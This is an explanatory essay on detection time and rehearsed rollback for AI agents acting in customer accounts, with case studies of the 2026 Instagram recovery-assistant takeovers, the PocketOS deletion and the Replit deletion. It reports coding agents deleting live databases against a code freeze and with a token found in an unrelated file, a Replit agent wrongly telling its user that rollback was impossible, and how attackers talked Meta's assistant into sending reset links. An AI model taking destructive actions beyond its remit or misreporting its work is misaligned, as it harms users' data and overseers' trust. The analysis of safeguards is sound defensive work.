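# Detection time and rehearsed rollback as safety criteria for AI agents that act in customer accounts

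## What detection time and rollback mean when software changes accounts

An AI agent is an AI system that produces text and also takes actions through software tools, such as changing a record or sending a payment. Companies now use agents to reset passwords, change contact details, issue refunds and move money in customers' accounts. Unlike a chatbot's wrong answer, which may mislead the person who reads it, an agent's wrong action changes the customer's account, and the change stays until someone finds and corrects it.

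The damage such an agent can do depends partly on two things that its operator, the company running it, can measure. The first is detection time, which is how long a wrong action would run before the operator knew of it. The second is whether the operator can undo the action and has shown this in practice. Both ideas come from the engineering of large computer services, where teams have long timed outages and practised recovering from them. They need some adjustment for accounts, because fixing a fault can end an outage but leave wrong account entries in place.

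### One wrong action through time

Detection time runs from the agent's first wrong action, such as a refund to the wrong customer, to the moment the operator learns of it, whether from an automatic alert, an employee or a customer. Containment time runs from detection to the moment no further wrong actions can occur. It depends on a stop control, a means of halting the agent at once, which trading rules call kill functionality. Restoration time also starts at detection and ends when the affected accounts have been corrected as far as possible. Some staff may therefore be repairing accounts while others are still trying to stop the agent.

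Notifying the customer is a separate event with its own date. After the Instagram takeovers of 2026, Meta disabled its AI-assisted recovery tool on the day it discovered the abuse, but five days later it still only intended to notify the users, according to Meta's *Incident Notification* (2026). Late notice matters because customers can often recognise a wrong change that looks ordinary in the operator's logs. They also need a way to report it. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) proposes giving every action an identifier so that the person affected can dispute it without access to an employee's agent console.

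Microsoft's cloud service Azure divides the same period a little differently. In O'Reilly's *Using Incident Metrics to Improve SRE at Scale*, the Microsoft engineer Martin Check describes a time to detect (until an operator can see the incident), a time to engage (until the right engineer is on it) and a time to fix (until that engineer has mitigated it). Azure starts the clock when the impact first becomes visible to the customer, even if its own monitoring missed it. For accounts, that can be too late. A customer may not notice for weeks that an agent has wrongly changed their recovery e-mail address, and the time to detect includes those weeks only if the clock starts when the agent makes the change.

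### Three meanings of rollback

An operator that promises it can "roll back" an agent may mean any of three operations, and success at one implies little about the others.

Version rollback returns the agent's model, prompt, tools or code to an earlier version. Building Agentic Enterprise's *Manage*, a chapter of a guide for companies, calls this the easy layer because ordinary software release tools already handle it. Version rollback stops a bad update from making new mistakes, but it does not repair the accounts that the update has already changed. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) likewise says that an operator who restores a self-modifying agent's old configuration still needs separate procedures for effects outside that configuration.

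Stopping an agent may also leave tasks unfinished, such as a queue of accepted refunds or a half-completed change of bank details. Staff have to pause these tasks, take them over by hand (engineers speak of draining the queue) or return them to whatever process existed before the agent. A careless stop can itself do harm. For example, if the agent has cancelled a customer's old payment instruction but not yet created the new one, the customer is left with none. Building an Agentic Enterprise also advises revoking the agent's credentials, since disabling its code alone may leave its access intact.

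Repairing records, messages and payments after the fact is the hardest operation. State reversal returns a record to its value before the wrong action. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sets three conditions for doing this exactly: someone must have recorded the earlier state in full, whoever restores it must already have the power to write it back without another person's help, and no outside party may have seen, received or acted on the changed state. An audit log can meet the first condition without meeting the other two.

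If state reversal fails, it may be possible to take a compensating action, which is a new action that offsets the old one, such as a credit after a wrong charge. Compensation is a weaker remedy, and *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) notes that it can itself fail, for example when the recipient of a mistaken payment has closed the account. An irreversible action is one that neither remedy can repair, such as the disclosure of a private message. How hard an action is to undo depends largely on where its effect occurs. Devvret Rishi of Rubrik, which sells a "rewind" function for agents, says in IT Brew's *How reversible is an agentic mistake?* that bank transfers and actions outside a company's own walls are harder to undo than changes to its internal records.

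Research on agents has paid little attention to detection time or rollback. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) coded 435 works on agents that keep information between sessions and found some kind of rollback mechanism in 27. That count includes mechanisms for correcting an agent's stored facts, undoing half-finished tasks and reversing effects such as payments. The paper describes the last kind as the rarest, and it does not present its collection as a complete survey of the field.

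### How many accounts go wrong

A simple formula connects the clock to the number of customers affected:

wrong actions = actions per hour × error rate × (detection time + containment time)

lasting harm = wrong actions × share that cannot be reversed

If a refund agent makes 6,000 account changes a day, or 250 an hour, and a bad update makes 2% of them wrong, the agent makes 5 wrong changes an hour. An operator who notices after one hour and needs ten minutes to stop the agent has about 6 accounts to repair. Gizmodo's *Meta Says Thousands of Instagram Accounts Were Breached* reports a filing that dates the start of the Instagram breach to 17 April and its discovery to 31 May, 44 days later. If the operator took 44 days to notice the faulty agent, it would have made about 5,280 wrong changes by then.

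| Detection time | Wrong changes by the time the agent stops | Left over if 90% can be reversed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | about 6 | fewer than 1 |
| 1 day | about 121 | about 12 |
| 1 week | about 841 | about 84 |
| 44 days | about 5,280 | about 528 |

Ten minutes of containment makes up a seventh of the total in the fast case but adds only about one account in the slow case. An operator that takes weeks to find its errors therefore gains almost nothing from a faster stop control. The slow case is also worse per account because, with errors occurring steadily over 44 days, the average wrong entry has stood for 22 days before anyone starts to correct it.

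The figure of 528 is probably too low, because it assumes that a change from April is as easy to reverse as one from yesterday. Recipients spend money, and backups expire. The customer and other staff also keep using the account, so restoring the old state may erase their later work. Waghmare and Sufi tested this problem on small text files, with four files, four situations and three recovery methods. Restoring a saved copy brought back the original text but erased any later legitimate edits. A method that merged the versions kept edits to separate paragraphs and left overlapping ones for someone to resolve. The test used synthetic files on a local machine, so it demonstrates the mechanism but doesn't give a rate for customer accounts. If delay lowered the reversible share in the example from 90% to 70%, the lasting harm would rise from 528 accounts to 1,584.

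Cloud engineers already use a similar formula to rank risks. Matt Brown, an engineer in Google Cloud's reliability team, estimates the expected yearly loss from a fault by adding the time to detect it to the time to repair it, then multiplying by the number of times it occurs a year and the share of users it affects. A fault that occurs every 90 days, lasts 90 minutes from onset to repair and affects a fifth of users has an expected loss of about 73 minutes a year. In *Know thy enemy*, Brown warns against treating these results as precise. The inputs usually come from intuition and experience, and he recommends estimating them only to within a factor of ten.

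That caution applies even more to agents. The refund example assumes a constant error rate, which may suit a bad update but not an attack that spreads once people share the trick. It also counts a mistaken five-dollar credit and an emptied account as one wrong action each, so an operator would have to do the calculation separately for each kind of action. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) explicitly includes the size of the harm, by analogy with how banks estimate loan losses. It sets severity equal to magnitude × (1 − recoverability), where recoverability is the chance of detecting the harm in time multiplied by the chance of remedying it once detected. If an operator can remedy 90% of the errors it catches in time, but catches only half of them in time, recoverability is 45%. Even a perfect repair procedure would raise it only to 50%.

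### What a checkable requirement has to state

Almost any company could claim to satisfy the rule "The operator shall detect errors promptly and be able to roll back." To make the rule checkable, the drafter has to specify which event the time limit runs from, whether the limit applies to an average or to every case, who must notice the error, which actions the rule covers, and what counts as a passed rehearsal.

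Measured recovery time depends on which event starts the clock. *Incident Metrics*, published by the software company GitLab, defines recovery time as the time from the start of customer impact to its mitigation. If nobody recorded when the impact started, the clock starts when staff declared the incident. This is a sensible way to fill gaps in a dashboard, but it leaves detection time out of the measure for those incidents. A rule for agents with the same fallback would understate recovery time most for the operators who keep the poorest records.

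Average detection times hide the slow cases that matter most. If an operator notices nine bad updates to the refund agent after an hour each and a tenth after 44 days, the median detection time is one hour and the mean is about 106 hours, yet the tenth update accounts for 99% of the wrong changes. In *Incident Metrics in SRE*, a report for Google, Davidovič used simulation to argue that mean recovery times are poorly suited to making decisions or tracking trends. GitLab uses a median over 30 days as its headline figure, with a target below 30 minutes, but it also aims to mitigate over 80% of serious incidents within 30 minutes and counts every incident that took longer than 60 minutes. For agents with access to money, a limit on the worst case seems more useful, though an operator can only show that it meets the limit for faults it has tested.

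The security firm Mandiant reports that in its 2025 investigations of computer intrusions, organisations found the first evidence themselves 52% of the time, outsiders told them in 34% of cases, and the attackers told them in the remaining 14%. These proportions may not apply to faulty agents, which don't hide as intruders do. But a rule that accepts notice from anyone would count a ransom demand as detection. At Azure, detection took ten times as long when customers found the outage before monitoring did. GitLab counts an incident as internally detected only if an automatic alert fired no later than when staff opened the incident, which stops teams from attaching an alert afterwards. Brown's clock stops only when the problem reaches someone, or something, capable of fixing it, so an unread complaint in a support queue would not count as detection.

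The list of covered actions should be based on their consequences. *When Agents Act Unwatched* recommends labelling each type of action before deployment as reversible, compensable, pausable or irreversible. It also recommends describing "undo" by its effect on the world, because cancelling a command does not remove data that someone has already copied.

A rehearsal means stopping the agent and recovering the accounts before either is needed, and measuring the result. *Lessons Learned from Twenty Years of Site Reliability Engineering*, by Walcer, Guliani and colleagues at Google, compares an untested recovery method to a ladder that people use for the first time during a fire, and recommends that teams verify both that the method works and that they know how to carry it out. In a convincing rehearsal for an account agent, the team would plant known errors in test accounts without telling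 the staff on duty, time each stage, and then compare every account with what it should contain. The expected contents have to include legitimate changes made after the error was planted. Otherwise, a restore that erased a week of customers' own updates would pass.

The operator also needs a record that an outsider can inspect. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* lists what to log during a canary release, in which a new agent version first receives a small share of traffic: the exact versions, the start and end times, the volume of exposure, the alerts, the reason for any rollback and the compensating actions. It also recommends a fixed stop condition and a named authority who can stop the release. The same entries would work for a rehearsal.

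### Error rates and irreversible actions

Most evaluations of agents measure how often they err, which is also a term in the formula. Cutting the error rate tenfold reduces the number of wrong actions as much as cutting the combined detection and containment time tenfold. But the error rate is harder to know in advance, because developers measure it before release on tasks they have chosen, and a later update or a new form of attack can change it without warning. Rare errors also tend to go unnoticed for longer. An error rate of 0.02% that goes unnoticed for 100 hours produces as many wrong refunds as a rate of 2% that someone catches after one hour.

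The software engineer Jack Vanlightly argues that recovery should be a safety requirement alongside error prevention. In *Remediation*, he also gives a reason for not letting the agent do the repair. In one case, a coding agent lost a user's files after misreading the result of its own command. When asked to reverse the operation, the agent was still misled in the same way and looked for the files in a folder that had never existed.

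*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025), which proposes shared systems for voiding agents' actions, warns that making actions easy to undo creates moral hazard. Developers have less reason to build good oversight, users have less reason to watch, and whoever runs the undo service bears the cost. The paper suggests insurance premiums or deductibles as a remedy. The risk of moral hazard is a good reason to require a low error rate as well as detection and rollback, rather than treat them as substitutes for it.

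Neither criterion protects against an action that is irreversible as soon as it happens. If an agent sends one customer's private messages to another, detection within a minute may prevent a second disclosure but cannot undo the first, so the safeguard has to come before the action. *When Agents Act Unwatched* argues that the less repairable an action is, the more evidence and independent review it needs before execution. For some actions, the operator can also build in a delay. If refunds wait an hour before the bank sends them, staff who catch a wrong one within that hour can cancel it.

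## The Instagram account-recovery assistant, 2026

In the spring of 2026, attackers took over as many as 20,225 Instagram accounts through an AI-assisted support tool. Meta, which owns Instagram, had built the tool for people locked out of their accounts. The timing and the repair are unusually well documented because US states require companies to report breaches of personal data. On 5 June 2026, Meta wrote to Nebraska's attorney general and filed a notice in Maine. The two documents give a start date, a discovery date, a count and a list of remedies. Journalists and security researchers have disputed nearly all of these details.

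### How the takeovers worked

Meta announced an AI support assistant in December 2025, according to Engadget's *Meta's AI support chatbot made it ridiculously easy for hackers* (2026). In March 2026, Meta extended AI support to all Facebook and Instagram accounts, promising an assistant that could "resolve account issues from start to finish" and reset passwords, as quoted in TechCrunch's *Instagram is alerting users who were targeted by hackers* (2026). A locked-out user could ask the recovery tool, which Meta calls High Touch Support in its breach notices, to e-mail them a password reset link.

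Videos on the messaging app Telegram showed how to misuse the assistant. The attacker used a VPN, a service that disguises a computer's location, to appear near the account's owner. They then started a password reset, opened a chat with the assistant and asked it to link a new e-mail address to the account. The system sent a confirmation code and then a reset link to the new address, and the attacker chose a new password. 404 Media's *Hackers Simply Asked Meta AI to Give Them Access* quotes the request from one video, a few short sentences containing the target's username and the attacker's e-mail address.

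Meta describes the fault more narrowly. The system should have compared the address in the request with the one on the account and refused if they differed, but it did not compare them properly and sent the link anyway. The attacker could then log in unless the owner had turned on two-factor authentication, which asks for a second proof of identity, such as a code sent to a phone.

Many of the thieves wanted short usernames, which collectors buy. The hackers behind one video claimed to have taken names worth more than half a million dollars, according to Krebs on Security (2026). Others defaced well-known accounts, including that of a senior US Space Force official. Someone also took over the dormant Obama White House account, but Meta disputes that they used this method (The Next Web, *Hackers asked Meta’s AI chatbot to hand over Instagram accounts*, 2026).

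### When it began and when Meta knew

The Office of the Maine Attorney General's *Data Breach Notices* (2026) lists 17 April as the date of the breach and 31 May as the date of discovery, a detection time of 44 days. The attackers took an average of about 460 accounts a day over that period.

The pace of takeovers was probably uneven. Krebs on Security reports that word of the method began spreading on several Telegram channels on 31 May, and The Decoder's *Hackers hijacked high-profile Instagram accounts by simply asking Meta's AI chatbot* dates the wave of high-profile takeovers from 29 May. Neither of Meta's filings gives daily counts. If the pace had been even, Meta would have had about 460 accounts to repair had it noticed after one day, and about 3,200 after a week. If most of the takeovers came in the last weekend, noticing any time before 29 May would have prevented most of the harm.

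The start date is also uncertain. The Decoder, citing the security blog The CyberSec Guru, dates the first mention of the method on Telegram to late March. *Meta’s AI Support Bot Is Giving Hackers Access* (Tangermann, 2026) reports that 404 Media reviewed Telegram messages suggesting the flaw was months old. However, the New York Times article *In AI blunder, more than 34,000 Instagram accounts were attacked* (Isaac and Tan, 2026) reports that hackers discovered the bug in May. The March and April dates can both be right if people discussed the method for some weeks before anyone used it successfully. If thieves were already taking accounts in late March, the detection time was about two months.

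Sources also disagree about when the period ended. The Decoder reports that Meta shipped an emergency fix on the evening of Friday 29 May, two days before the date Meta gives for discovering the vulnerability. Both dates could be correct only if some staff knew on Friday and Meta's filing dates discovery from a later event, such as confirmation that attackers had exploited the flaw. Krebs on Security, citing the same blog, says only that the patch came "over the weekend", which would fit 31 May. The difference hardly matters for detection time, since 42 days is about as bad as 44. It matters more for containment, because if Meta shipped the fix on Friday evening, its first attempt to stop the takeovers may not have worked.

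### What Meta stopped and what it restored

Meta lists its remedies in the letter to Nebraska. Some of the dates below come from Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, and from the Maine filing.

| Date in 2026 | Step | Kind of remedy |
|---|---|---|
| 31 May | Meta disabled the tool | Containment: the tool could issue no more links |
| 31 May | Meta invalidated the outstanding reset links | Containment: thieves could not use links they already held |
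| Probably 1 June | Meta put affected accounts behind a mandatory security checkpoint | Containment: whoever held the account had to authenticate before using it |
| From 1 June | Meta told users to reset their passwords and authenticate again | State reversal, as far as control of the account goes |
| 5 June | Meta notified state attorneys general | Disclosure |
| 19 June | Date Meta gave for formal notices to users | Disclosure |

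Invalidating the links was as necessary as disabling the tool, because anyone who had already received a link could otherwise have used it after the shutdown. The checkpoint then shut out thieves who were already inside accounts, but it also shut out the owners until they proved who they were.

By Meta's account, it stopped new takeovers within a day of discovering them, but some evidence suggests otherwise. On Tuesday 2 June, according to TechCrunch, more users reported losing their accounts, and members of a Telegram channel claimed that they could still exploit the assistant. TechCrunch cautioned that the thieves may not have used the same technique each time. Android Authority's *Instagram accounts continue to be hacked* repeats an unconfirmed claim that Meta had only removed a "Get Support" button and left the underlying interface open to anyone who could send it scripted requests. Yet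 several hacking channels had earlier said that the method no longer worked, according to a 404 Media passage reproduced by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. The Decoder describes a second method, through Facebook's recovery process, which was reportedly still open. Some of the late takeovers may have used that method.

Internal Meta documents raise a separate doubt about how much the company turned off. According to Isaac and Tan, staff agreed "to leave all products on" and to pause one experiment, named "IG Forgot Password Chat". This is consistent with the letter if that experiment was the tool Meta says it disabled. But then Meta disabled only that tool and kept the rest of its AI support running while it reviewed similar recovery processes for the same flaw.

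Returning the accounts took longer than stopping the attack. Business Insider (2026) reported that three high-profile accounts appeared to be back with their owners by Tuesday afternoon. In a post quoted by Business Today (2026) on 4 June, the spokesman wrote that Meta had secured the affected accounts and was "now working to restore access". The company later told Gizmodo that it had restored access. Meta could not finish this step alone, because each owner had to prove their identity and choose a new password. Some struggled to do this, including one user quoted by CPO Magazine who spent six hours looking for human help and received four broken links in a row from the support assistant.

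A new password also leaves the thief's other changes in place. More than 3,500 accounts had their usernames changed, according to documents that Isaac and Tan saw. Meta controls usernames, so it could in principle take a stolen one back even from someone who had bought it, but Meta mentions no such step in its letter. It cannot reverse the sale itself, which took place outside Instagram. It can delete a post that a thief made in the owner's name, but people who have already seen the post may remember it.

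Meta cannot reverse any disclosure of private information. The attackers could have read direct messages, dates of birth, phone numbers and details of linked accounts. Meta wrote that it was "unaware of what, if any, personal information was accessed", so they may have read a great deal, and Meta could not tell the owners which messages to worry about. According to the Maine filing, it did not offer the owners identity-theft protection.

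Before the formal notice, Instagram e-mailed users in the first week of June to say that it had detected "suspicious activity" and to ask them to reset their passwords. The formal notice of the incident was dated 19 days after discovery and 63 days after the first listed takeover.

### How firm the count is

The figure of 20,225 covers accounts where someone had reset the password through the support tool, the owner had not enabled two-factor authentication, and an unauthorised person had probably logged in. Meta calls it an upper bound because some of the people who logged in may have been the rightful owners, using the tool as intended. Press reports differ on whether it is a maximum or a minimum. This Week in Security's *Meta confirms thousands of Instagram accounts were hacked* gives "at least 20,225", and The Decoder's *Instagram AI chatbot breach may have affected over to 20,000 accounts*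 (2026) describes it both ways.

The figure would not be an upper bound if thieves also got past two-factor authentication, since Meta's definition leaves those victims out. Engadget and The Decoder both cite security researchers who said they did. Jane Manchun Wong, a researcher known for taking apart apps to find unreleased features, said she lost a secondary account that had the protection on, according to Android Authority. However, the hackers who published the video said their method failed on every account with the protection enabled, according to Krebs on Security. They were boasting about the exploit and had little reason to understate it, so their word carries some weight. Part of the disagreement may come from the confirmation code in the videos, which the system sent to the attacker's own address. Observers could easily have mistaken it for the owner's second factor. Wong's account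 may also have been taken over by another method.

It is also unclear whether the total of 20,225 covers only the US. Maine's form has a field for the total number of persons affected, "including residents", and doesn't specify whether to include people outside the US. ClaimDepot's *Meta Data Breach Impacts 20,225 U.S. Instagram Users* (2026) treats it as a US figure, but the state counts suggest otherwise. Meta reported 30 affected users in Maine and 37 in Nebraska, which together have about 1% of the US population. If these states were typical, the US total would be around 6,700, a third of 20,225. This is a crude estimate from 67 people, and owners of valuable usernames may cluster in other states, but it makes a worldwide count more likely.

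The internal documents put the number of affected accounts at roughly 34,000, of which 20,000 were breached, according to Isaac and Tan. The number breached matches the Maine figure of 20,225. The article does not define the other 14,000 or so, but they may be accounts where the attacker obtained a link or reset the password but could not log in. If so, the tool still took a wrong action on those accounts, and 34,000 may be the better measure of how often it failed, while 20,225 may be the better measure of how many people it exposed.

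### The dispute over the cause

Meta attributes the takeovers to a fault in ordinary software. It told the attorneys general that the tool "worked properly and functioned as intended" and that a bug in a separate code path let the wrong addresses through. Stone likewise said that back-end checks had failed and that the AI agent was not to blame.

Critics answer that Meta had given the assistant powers that the people talking to it did not have. The CyberSec Guru, as reported by The Decoder, calls this a "confused deputy", an old computer-security term for a program that an outsider tricks into using its greater privileges on their behalf. A stranger who isn't logged in cannot change an account's e-mail address, but the assistant could do it for them. The Next Web's *Hackers hijacked Instagram accounts by asking Meta’s own AI chatbot* concludes that once an agent has authority to act, security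 depends on whether it can verify who is asking. The same outlet argues that a human support worker would have checked, but human support may be less reliable than that. Ian Goldin, a threat researcher at the network company Lumen, told Krebs on Security that attackers can talk human staff into handing over accounts too, and that AI bots are equally open to persuasion.

The two explanations are closer than the argument between them suggests, because both place the missing safeguard outside the language model. The Decoder proposes a fixed check that the assistant cannot waive, such as a confirmation sent to the e-mail address already on file. Meta has promised a fixed check too, which would compare the address in the request with the account's records. Either would have stopped a thief who controlled only the new address, however persuasively they wrote. The confused deputy therefore explains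 the case better than "prompt injection", a label The Decoder also uses, which refers to text that an AI model wrongly treats as an instruction.

It remains in dispute whether Meta should have connected the assistant to password resets before testing every way a reset could happen. In March the company had said that it was "rigorously testing each of these AI systems", as quoted in Help Net Security's *Hackers used Meta’s AI support system to hijack over 20,000 Instagram accounts* (2026). Testers could have found nothing wrong with the assistant's conversations and still missed a fault in the code it called. If Meta's explanation is right, rolling back the model would not have helped, because an earlier version would have called the same faulty code.

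Meta promised to fix the check before relaunching the tool, but neither filing gives a date. Meta also notified Vermont, according to ClaimDepot. The legal consequences appear small so far, as no lawsuit or official investigation into the takeovers has come to light.

### What could have shortened the 44 days

Neither filing explains how Meta found out about the attacks. By 31 May the attackers had defaced famous accounts and were sharing their method openly, so Meta may have learned of the attacks from this publicity. In principle, several earlier signals were available to it.

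The simplest way to detect the fault sooner would have been an alert whenever the system sent a reset link to an address that was not on the account. By Meta's description, the system should have refused every such request, so the first link would have been enough to justify calling an engineer. The alert would have had to run separately from the recovery code, since a monitor that relied on the faulty check would have missed the same cases. Meta probably had the necessary records. On the day of discovery it identified and cancelled the links that had come through the vulnerable path, and within five days it had counted the affected accounts by state. If it could find these cases in its logs in June, a daily search might have found the first ones in April, though it is unknown whether the logs were complete enough then.

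A message to the old address, such as "Someone has asked to reset your password using a new e-mail address", would have alerted the owner. Most people would act on that warning, and it would work even if Meta's engineers had never thought of this particular bug. It depends on the owner still reading that mailbox, which is a weakness in a tool for people who have lost access to theirs. A notice alone would speed up detection, while requiring the owner's approval before the reset would prevent the takeover.

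Meta had advertised a third kind of signal. It said in its March announcement, quoted by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, that its AI could recognise a takeover from a combination of a new location, a changed password and edits to the profile. The attackers' VPNs would have weakened the location signal, but a password reset through the support tool followed by a new username is still suspicious, and that sequence occurred thousands of times.

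Complaints should also have helped Meta detect the thefts. When a thief changes the password, the owner of an active account finds out at the next login. If attackers were taking accounts at close to the average rate, hundreds of people a day had a reason to contact Meta from mid-April. The number who did is not public. In late May and June, users who had lost accounts told reporters that they could not reach a human. If that was also true in April, Meta had made the victims' reports harder to notice by sending them to the kind of automated support that had caused the problem.

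### Whether a limit on error rates would have caught it

Suppose Meta had been allowed to run the tool only while fewer than 1% of its password resets were wrong. The filings do not include the total number of resets. If the tool sent 100,000 links a day, an average of 460 wrong ones would be 0.46%, which is within the limit for the 44 days as a whole. The tool would have failed on any single day with 1,000 or more wrong links, which may have happened only in the last weekend. Even on such a day, or if it handled fewer resets, the limit would have worked only if someone had noticed that the resets were wrong.

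That condition is the main difficulty. A tester who judged the assistant by whether it understood and completed the request would have scored a takeover as a success. Customer-service measures have the same flaw. Meta told the New York Times that automated agents had helped raise the number of users recovering hacked accounts in the United States and Canada by 30% in the previous year. That figure predates the attack and may be sound, but a count of completed recoveries would also rise when a thief completed one.

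A different test could have found the flaw before release. On every route into the recovery system, a tester would have asked for a reset link to be sent to an address that did not belong to the account, and a single success would have been reason to stop the launch. This test sets a limit of zero on a specific forbidden action, and it works only for actions that someone has thought to forbid and test. After release, Meta could not have used an average error rate to find the takeovers, because it would have had to detect them before it could count them as errors.

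## Deleted customer records at PocketOS and Replit

Meta took 44 days to notice the Instagram takeovers. At PocketOS in April 2026 and on the Replit platform in July 2025, the user noticed the damage the same day, but recovering the data was harder. Both cases involved coding agents, which write software and run commands for a developer. Neither agent dealt with customers, but one deleted rental customers' bookings and the other deleted business contacts. The operator of an account agent would depend on similar backups.

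### One deletion at PocketOS

PocketOS makes software that car rental firms use to manage reservations, payments and customer files. On Friday 24 April 2026, an agent running on Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6 in the code editor Cursor was working on a routine task in the company's staging environment, a copy of the system meant for testing. The agent tried to fix a credential mismatch by deleting a storage volume at PocketOS's cloud host, Railway, and that volume held the live database.

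PocketOS founder Jer Crane describes the deletion in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. Railway accepts commands from any program that presents a valid token, which works like a password. The agent found one in an unrelated file. Crane had created it for adding and removing web domains, and he did not know that it could also delete storage. Railway required no confirmation, and the deletion took 9 seconds.

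Crane alerted Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, within ten minutes. Few operators would notice a fault faster, but the agent had done all the damage in a single command, so a stop control would not have helped either.

The backups were on the same volume as the database and were deleted with it. Railway warned of this in its documentation, and the current version of *Backups* still lists it as a caveat. Such backups help if someone corrupts the data, but not if someone deletes the volume. At least one customer had seen the danger before the incident. In *Is there a way to protect PG backups (from volume wipe)* on Railway's forum, tlonny worried about accidentally wiping the live volume and losing the backups too.

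The newest copy Crane could restore was three months old. On Saturday morning, people arrived to collect cars from rental firms that no longer had any record of them. Crane spent the day helping the firms rebuild bookings from calendars, confirmation e-mails and the records of Stripe, which processes their payments. Firms that had joined PocketOS in the previous three months had no account in the restored database, but Stripe was still billing them. Crane expected this to take weeks to sort out.

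### How the missing three months came back

Crane published his account on Saturday, more than 30 hours after the deletion, when Railway still could not tell him whether it could recover the newer data. On Sunday he posted that Railway had recovered it, according to ABC News (Leib, 2026, *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*). *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) dates the post to Monday 27 April, probably because of time zones. Railway's own account, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* (Abdelwahab), also states that PocketOS has all its data back, so the reports of a permanent three-month loss are out of date.

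Crane and Cooper both say that the restore took 30 minutes from the time they got in touch, but it came about two days after detection. It is unclear when Cooper learned how serious the loss was. Crane's first post quotes a reply from Cooper, but further down Crane complains that Cooper had not responded publicly. If the technical work took only half an hour, PocketOS spent most of the two days waiting for its request to reach someone who could act on it.

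According to Abdelwahab, Railway keeps off-site "disaster backups" for every customer in case hardware fails or a data centre is lost. He adds that the agent's command made PocketOS's ordinary backups "look unavailable" in the dashboard, which suggests that some of those survived too. He does not say which copy Railway restored or when Railway made it, so the recovery point (the latest moment to which data can be restored) is unknown, although the phrase "all their data" implies that it was close to the deletion.

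Neither company has explained how it combined the recovered database with the one the rental firms had been using since Saturday. By Sunday, that older database presumably contained new bookings and records rebuilt by hand. Replacing it with the recovered one would have erased them, as in the file-recovery test by Waghmare and Sufi.

### Replit's false report about recovery

Jason Lemkin, an investor who runs the software-industry community SaaStr, was building an app on Replit, where users describe what they want and an agent writes the code. On 18 July 2025, nine days into the work, the agent deleted the app's database, which held records of 1,206 executives and more than 1,196 companies. Lemkin had declared a code freeze, an instruction to change nothing, and repeated it many times, according to SaaStr's *Replit's New Release Address Most of the Challenges We Hit Vibe Coding*.

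The agent then told Lemkin that it had destroyed every version of the database, so a rollback could not restore it. Lemkin tried the rollback anyway and it worked, according to a post of his quoted by the AI Incident Database.

Reports differ on who restored the data. Fortune's *AI coding tool Replit wiped database, called it a catastrophic failure* (2025) reports that Lemkin recovered it "manually", while a Fast Company article reposted in *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos* credits Replit. Lemkin's own post fits Fortune's account if "manually" means that he started the rollback himself. The only date for the restore comes from a news aggregator, Particle News, whose *Replit CEO apologizes and rolls out guardrails after AI deleted production database* puts it on 19 July, a day after the deletion, and reports that all the lost records were recovered. How long the rollback itself took is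 not public.

Replit's quick-start documentation already explained that a rollback also reverts database changes, as The Stack's *Vibe coding CEO deletes production database* pointed out. According to SaaStr, the agent had no access to Replit's internal documentation on backups and rollback. If so, its answer was a guess stated as fact. Vanlightly calls it lucky that Lemkin ignored the advice. Neon, which hosts Replit's databases, typically kept their history for up to seven days, so Lemkin might have lost the records permanently if he had believed the agent for a week.

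Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and announced several changes within 72 hours. They included separate databases for development and live use, one-click restores, a planning mode in which the agent cannot change anything, and agent access to Replit's documentation. SaaStr welcomed the changes but doubted that the planning mode would enforce a code freeze. Replit now states that its agent cannot modify the live database, but the agent's changes can still reach it indirectly. When a user publishes an app, Replit applies structural changes from the development database to the live one, including deleted columns and tables. If the agent deleted a column during development and the user published without noticing, live data could presumably be lost.

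### Who was responsible

Masad accepted that Replit should have made the deletion impossible. SaaStr admitted it was partly at fault because it had never thought to ask whether the preview and the live app used the same database.

Responsibility for the PocketOS deletion is more disputed. Crane blamed Cursor, which advertises guardrails against destructive commands, and Railway, whose design he considered even worse. He had paid for Anthropic's top model and written explicit safety rules for the project, but the agent deleted the data anyway. He concluded that written instructions to a model are only advice, so enforcement has to come from the systems that carry out its commands. Leib asked Cursor and Anthropic for comment, and Tom's Hardware reported seeing no statement from either.

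Railway put more of the blame on the customer. Cooper told ABC News that a "rogue customer AI" had used a token with full permissions and an old route into Railway's system. Railway delayed deletions made through its dashboard by 48 hours, but not those made through the old route. Abdelwahab wrote that Railway had treated the agent's command like any other authenticated request. Both men said Railway had since added the delay to the old route, and Abdelwahab wrote that it now delays the deletion of backups too. If both delays had been in place on 24 April, Crane would have had almost the full 48 hours to cancel the command.

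They also disagreed about tokens. Crane complained that every Railway token gave full access and that customers could not restrict one by operation, environment or resource. Abdelwahab answered that narrower tokens existed, including some limited to a single project or environment, but conceded that Railway had not made the right choice obvious. Both have a point, because apart from a separate system for outside apps, the tokens Abdelwahab lists restrict where a program can act, and he doesn't mention limits on which commands it can give. A token for managing the live site's domains would probably need access to the live environment, so it might still have been able to delete the volume there.

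The hosts of the podcast *Claude Deletes a Company, But It's Not Really Claude's Fault* put more weight on PocketOS's own practices, citing a powerful credential in a plain text file and backups on the same volume as the data. They also suspect that nobody had tested a recovery. Crane's defence is that Railway buried the warning about backups in its documentation and gave no warning about the token. This defence is stronger for the token than for the backups, because at least one other customer had discovered the backup problem and asked for a fix.

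Any of these parties could have prevented the deletion, but only PocketOS and Railway could have made it easy to recover from. A separate copy or a delay before deletion would also have allowed recovery if the command had come from a thief with a stolen token or from a tired employee, so the storage arrangements matter more here than why the agent sent the command. After the recovery, Crane praised Cooper's quick response. He told ABC News, "I thought we were protected," and said he would keep using AI every day.

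### What a rehearsal would have shown

If PocketOS had scheduled daily snapshots and tested its backups by restoring the latest one, the test would have passed because the volume was still there. The team would then have had reason to think it could lose at most a day's data. It would have discovered the three-month gap only if it had run the test as though the volume was gone.

Such an exercise would also have shown that PocketOS could not complete the recovery by itself. Railway's customers could restore ordinary backups from its dashboard, but only Railway could restore from its disaster backups. PocketOS therefore did not meet Waghmare and Sufi's condition that whoever restores the data can do it alone. Crane also complained that Railway had published no time limit for recovery.

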